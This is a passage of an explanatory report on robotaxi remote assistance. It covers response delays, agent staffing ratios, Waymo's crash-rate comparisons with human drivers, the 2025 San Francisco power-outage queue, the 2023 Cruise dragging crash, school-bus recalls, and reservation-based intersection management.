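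In remote driving, a person steers the car over a video link, so delays matter much more. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 for those abroad. If the video and the returning command each take 150 milliseconds, a car at 25 miles an hour travels more than three metres in that time, before counting the driver's reaction time. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

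An extra tenth of a second matters little when an agent needs several seconds to answer a question. What the car does if no answer comes matters more. Aurora requires that a missing answer not affect safety for its driverless trucks, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The truck would then, for example, pull off the freeway by itself.

### How many cars per agent

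In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. Not every car is in service at once, so each agent probably covers fewer cars than that. Waymo treated its exact ratios as confidential. Half of its agents are in the Philippines.

This ratio shows that 70 agents could not be driving all 3,000 cars remotely, but it doesn't establish how often the cars need help, contrary to an argument posted by Human Progress, a website run by the Cato Institute, that it proves the software handles the vast majority of situations by itself. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles per agent-hour. If each agent spent half of every hour answering questions that took 30 seconds each, that would be 60 answers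 an hour, or about one every six miles. The same 70 agents could also be idle most of the time.

Companies haven't published the number of requests per mile, which would settle the matter. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. It found no federal standards for staffing, qualifications or response times. California sets training requirements for remote staff. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the same Human Progress post, but have since loosened the rule.

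Markey's office also criticised Waymo because its agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo replied that it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate. The agents' knowledge of those rules seems a more serious concern than the longer delay, because some of the questions they answer are about what the law requires.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

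The main peer-reviewed comparison comes largely from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% less frequent than among human drivers, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent.

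The human crash rate, or benchmark, comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because crash rates differ within a city, they gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. In Waymo's latest figures, the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

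The crash rates count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car has the same record as either of them. Dividing crashes by total miles for the humans would wrongly make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

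Robotaxi companies must report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to anyone. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. The researchers therefore concentrated on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

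NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for this. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the adjusted human benchmark of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

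| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The figures count every crash regardless of fault, and rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of these by running into the robotaxi. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research organisation funded by American insurers, supports this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the study found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

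IIHS researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes were serious enough that police would normally record them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

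San Francisco's smaller reduction may be due to inconsistent police reporting standards, according to Streetsblog USA. If the city's police record fewer minor crashes between human drivers than IIHS assumed, the human crash rate there would appear lower than it is. Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, and injuries are harder to overlook than minor damage.

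The IIHS study is an important check because Waymo did not choose the method, but it still depends on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction. It can't show whether automated cars crash less overall, because a fleet could have a small share of intersection crashes only because it has many crashes of another kind.

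None of these comparisons accounts for every difference between robotaxi and human driving. The human average includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars, so a sober driver in a new car is a tougher standard. To account for the age of the cars, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo with drivers of recent models. Waymo had about 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Time of day is harder to adjust for, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the comparison understates their advantage. The results also don't apply to freeways, snow or places that Waymo has not mapped.

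### Why deaths don't settle it yet

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.3 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16% chance of having at most one death over that distance. By the rule of three, even a record without any deaths would only just show that the fleet's rate was below the national one. The national rate is also a rough standard, because it includes freeways and country roads.

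In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The robotaxi was not at fault, but a count of Waymo's fatal crashes that ignores fault has to include this one. Because so few deaths are expected, one such crash changes the comparison a great deal.

The evidence on serious injuries is firmer. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. The low count may be partly luck, and the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nearly 9, but that would still be about 85% below the human benchmark. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, since many of the same kinds of crash cause them. But a rare software fault, shared by every car running the same software, could cause deaths in situations that have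 hardly come up yet.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software was designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sent requests to remote agents to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than agents could answer them, as Waymo (2025) acknowledged. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

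As a hypothetical example, suppose a city has 800 robotaxis on the road and 40 remote agents, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, so the agents are busy only about a sixth of the time.

Now the lights go out, and each moving car asks for help every four minutes on average. That is 200 requests a minute at first, far more than the agents can answer. The queue grows, but not for ever, because a car that is waiting does not send another request. It levels off when the number of moving cars, $M$, produces only as many requests as the agents can handle:

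$$\frac{M}{4} = 80, \quad\text{so}\quad M = 320.$$

The other 480 cars, 60% of the fleet, are standing still and blocking the road. Even with the agents working at full speed and giving 80 answers a minute, each car waits an average of six minutes for help that takes 30 seconds.

Avoiding a queue would take about 90 agents, although seven could handle the average demand on a normal day. A few agents can support many vehicles only while the vehicles need help at different times, as is also true of one person supervising many drones.

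Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Clearing the streets was difficult because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, points out that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately. Waymo had staff to respond to each car's request for help, but it also needed someone to decide what order the cars should move in.

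Afterwards, Waymo updated its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue far more than hiring agents would. In the example, if each car requested help every 40 minutes instead of every four, 40 agents would easily be enough. But the update removes some human checks, so the software has to interpret more dark intersections correctly by itself.

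Since July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an order from emergency officials. Such an order might have kept more robotaxis out of the affected streets, but it could not have helped those already stuck.

### Pulling over with someone under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped on top of her. It then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

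The car was moving to reach its fallback state. After most minor collisions, the safest response is to leave the lane, where other traffic might hit the car. Cruise's software was designed to pull over after some collisions and stay in place after others. It wrongly classified this one as an impact to the side of the car, so it started to pull over. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that a camera had captured the woman's legs during the dragging, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. The car finally stopped because a wheel was turning unexpectedly, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

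The engineers concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and checked before driving on. Remote assistance could do little because the manoeuvre took only seconds. A person would have helped only if the software had been required to keep the car still until someone looked.

That rule would have been right in October 2023 but could be wrong elsewhere. A car that waits for permission after every slight contact may block an ambulance or get hit from behind. In the power cut, robotaxis caused trouble by staying still when they should have moved. No single fallback is safe on every road, so the choice depends on the same sensors and software that may have just failed. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent confirms. Their safety in a similar crash would therefore depend on detecting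 the person before they pull over.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. It told NHTSA that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. If the estimate was right, the flaw had only a 5% to 39% chance of showing up in that distance, so a good record up to then would have been little reassurance.

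*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, although neither company had driven much more than a million miles in the data. One company's crash rate is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

Cruise's handling of the crash did as much damage to the company as the crash itself. Its staff told regulators about the collision but did not clearly disclose the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

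### School buses and wrong advice

Waymo has also recalled its software several times, usually by sending an update to the cars. It issued one recall in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle, and another that year after a car hit a utility pole. It issued a recall in 2025 after collisions with gates and chains.

The school bus cases are more revealing because a later one involved a remote agent. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out. In 2025, NHTSA began investigating after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district reported a series of similar violations, some after Waymo had changed its software. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 cars.

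In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB, which is investigating, described these events in a preliminary report in March.

Every company that Markey questioned had assured him that its software would reject unsafe advice. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on this. The assurance probably holds for only some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist. But if the car can't tell whether a bus's signals are on and its software refers the question to an agent, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Agents may have the most influence in these cases. A second agent could check the answer, though that would double the work for such questions, or the car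 could wait until the bus leaves.

### Reserving space at an intersection

So far, robotaxis have taken over the driver's job without changing how drivers share the road. In 2004, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a more radical change called autonomous intersection management, in which a computer at the intersection replaces the traffic lights and reserves space and time for each car.

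An approaching car sends the computer its expected arrival time, speed, size and intended direction. The computer divides the intersection into a grid of small squares and simulates the car's path across it, noting which squares the car would occupy at each moment. If no other car has reserved those squares for those moments, the computer grants the request. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. A car without a reservation must stop before it enters. The computer normally handles requests in the order they arrive.

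If each square is 2 metres wide, a 5-metre car travelling at 15 metres a second occupies it for $7/15$, or about 0.47, seconds. With a quarter of a second added before and after, the next car has to arrive about one second behind the first. If it was due 0.3 seconds behind, it loses about 0.7 seconds by slowing down. At a traffic light that is red for 30 seconds of every minute, half the cars wait an average of 15 seconds, so the average delay across all cars is 7.5 seconds even with no queue.

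In Dresner and Stone's simulations, reservations cut delays at busy intersections from tens of seconds to a few seconds or less. The method resembles the drone companies' comparison of flight plans, but the margins are far smaller and the cars are already moving. If a tyre bursts in the middle of the intersection, cars with valid reservations may be only a second away. In later work, Dresner and Stone had the computer stop admitting cars and warn the others as soon as it was notified of a crash, which made the simulated pile-ups much smaller.

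Human drivers are the main obstacle because they can't negotiate a reservation by radio or cross a square at a time promised to the tenth of a second. So Dresner and Stone added a version that keeps traffic lights for people and lets automated cars cross on red when they can reserve a free path. But the computer has to keep clear every square that a human driver with a green light might use, which takes up most of the spare room.

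Later research, also involving Stone, estimated that about 90% of cars would need to be automated for this version to bring a clear benefit, and proposed changes that would help when fewer are. Even at 90%, traffic would often be mixed. With 20 cars near an intersection, the chance that all of them are automated is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Pedestrians and cyclists would still need a protected time to cross, and they won't all carry a radio.

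No one has a strong reason to go first, either. A city that installed the computers would get little benefit until most cars could use them, and a buyer would get little from a car that could reserve space at intersections until cities had installed the computers. Robotaxi companies instead build cars that work with existing lights, signs and drivers, so they can open a service without waiting for a city to rebuild its intersections.
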